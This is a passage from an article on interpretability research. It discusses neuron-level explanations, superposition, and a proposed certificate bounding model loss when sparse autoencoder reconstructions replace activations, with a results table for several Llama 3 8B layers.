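Much of the work of explaining a decision would remain. Nobody can read 286,000 neurons. A single answer depends on fewer, and Arora and colleagues developed a way to trace the ones that matter. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, so someone would still have to group the neurons and test each group together. Neurons in the MLPs also don't explain why an attention head attended to one word rather than another. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

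Readable neurons wouldn't settle the dispute over superposition either. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, for example if features are perpendicular to one another but don't line up with the neurons. Finding readable neurons would therefore remove one argument for superposition without disproving it. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, and all of them write into an activation of 4,096 numbers, so their output directions have to overlap even if each neuron has a clear role. It is still unknown whether later layers separate these contributions or respond to a few continuous variables, as in the drawing network.

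### Certifying a dictionary

For people who go on using SAEs, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, propose a certificate that a dictionary preserves enough of a model's behaviour. They replace the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, let the rest of the model run, and measure its loss, here the average number of bits by which it fails to predict the next token. The certificate is an upper bound on the original model's loss, calculated by way of the SAE:

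model's loss ≤ loss with the SAE + average change in loss + Δη + sampling margin

The first term uses only features that appeared in a separate sample of text. η is the share of new inputs that need some other feature, and Δ is the largest possible change in loss. The sampling margin shrinks as the number of test texts grows. A dictionary passes if the bound is lower than the loss from guessing every token with equal probability, which is 16.97 bits for Llama 3 8B. The model's actual loss is about 5.3 bits.

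The table shows five of the eight layers they tested in that model. The bound assumes unlimited test data, and the last column shows how often the reconstruction preserved the model's most likely next token.

| Layer | Loss with the SAE | Change in loss | Bound | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.7 | 10.4 | 26.3 | 0.8% |
| 12 | 12.1 | 6.8 | 19.3 | 14.7% |
| 20 | 8.7 | 3.5 | 12.5 | 36.2% |
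| 24 | 7.9 | 2.6 | 10.7 | 46.6% |
| 30 | 6.2 | 0.9 | 7.2 | 67.0% |

Layers 4 and 12 can't pass with any amount of data. The test may be partly responsible, because it kept the 64 most active features regardless of the rule the SAE was trained with. The choice of layer mattered much less in GPT-2 small.

The standard for passing is very low. Layer 20 passes even though the reconstruction changes the most likely token nearly two-thirds of the time. The random baselines of Korznikov and colleagues might also pass at some layers, since they reconstruct activations almost as well as trained SAEs. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal did check that it matters which features are active. When they kept the activity values but assigned them to other features at random, the change in loss grew substantially in all three models. They point out that a dictionary of unreadable features could give the same result,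 and that their certificate covers only predictions, not what the features mean or what causal role they play.

It is also an average over many texts, so it can't show whether the explanation of a single answer is accurate. One of their prompts states that no protein in a tray is insoluble, that every enzyme in the tray is a protein, and that catalase is an enzyme in the tray. It ends with "Therefore, Catalase is not", and the model's next token is "insol", the start of "insoluble". At layer 24, which passes, the most likely next token becomes "a" when the reconstruction replaces the activation. The three features listed for this prompt still look like a reasonable explanation, because one of them promotes "dissolve" and "soluble".
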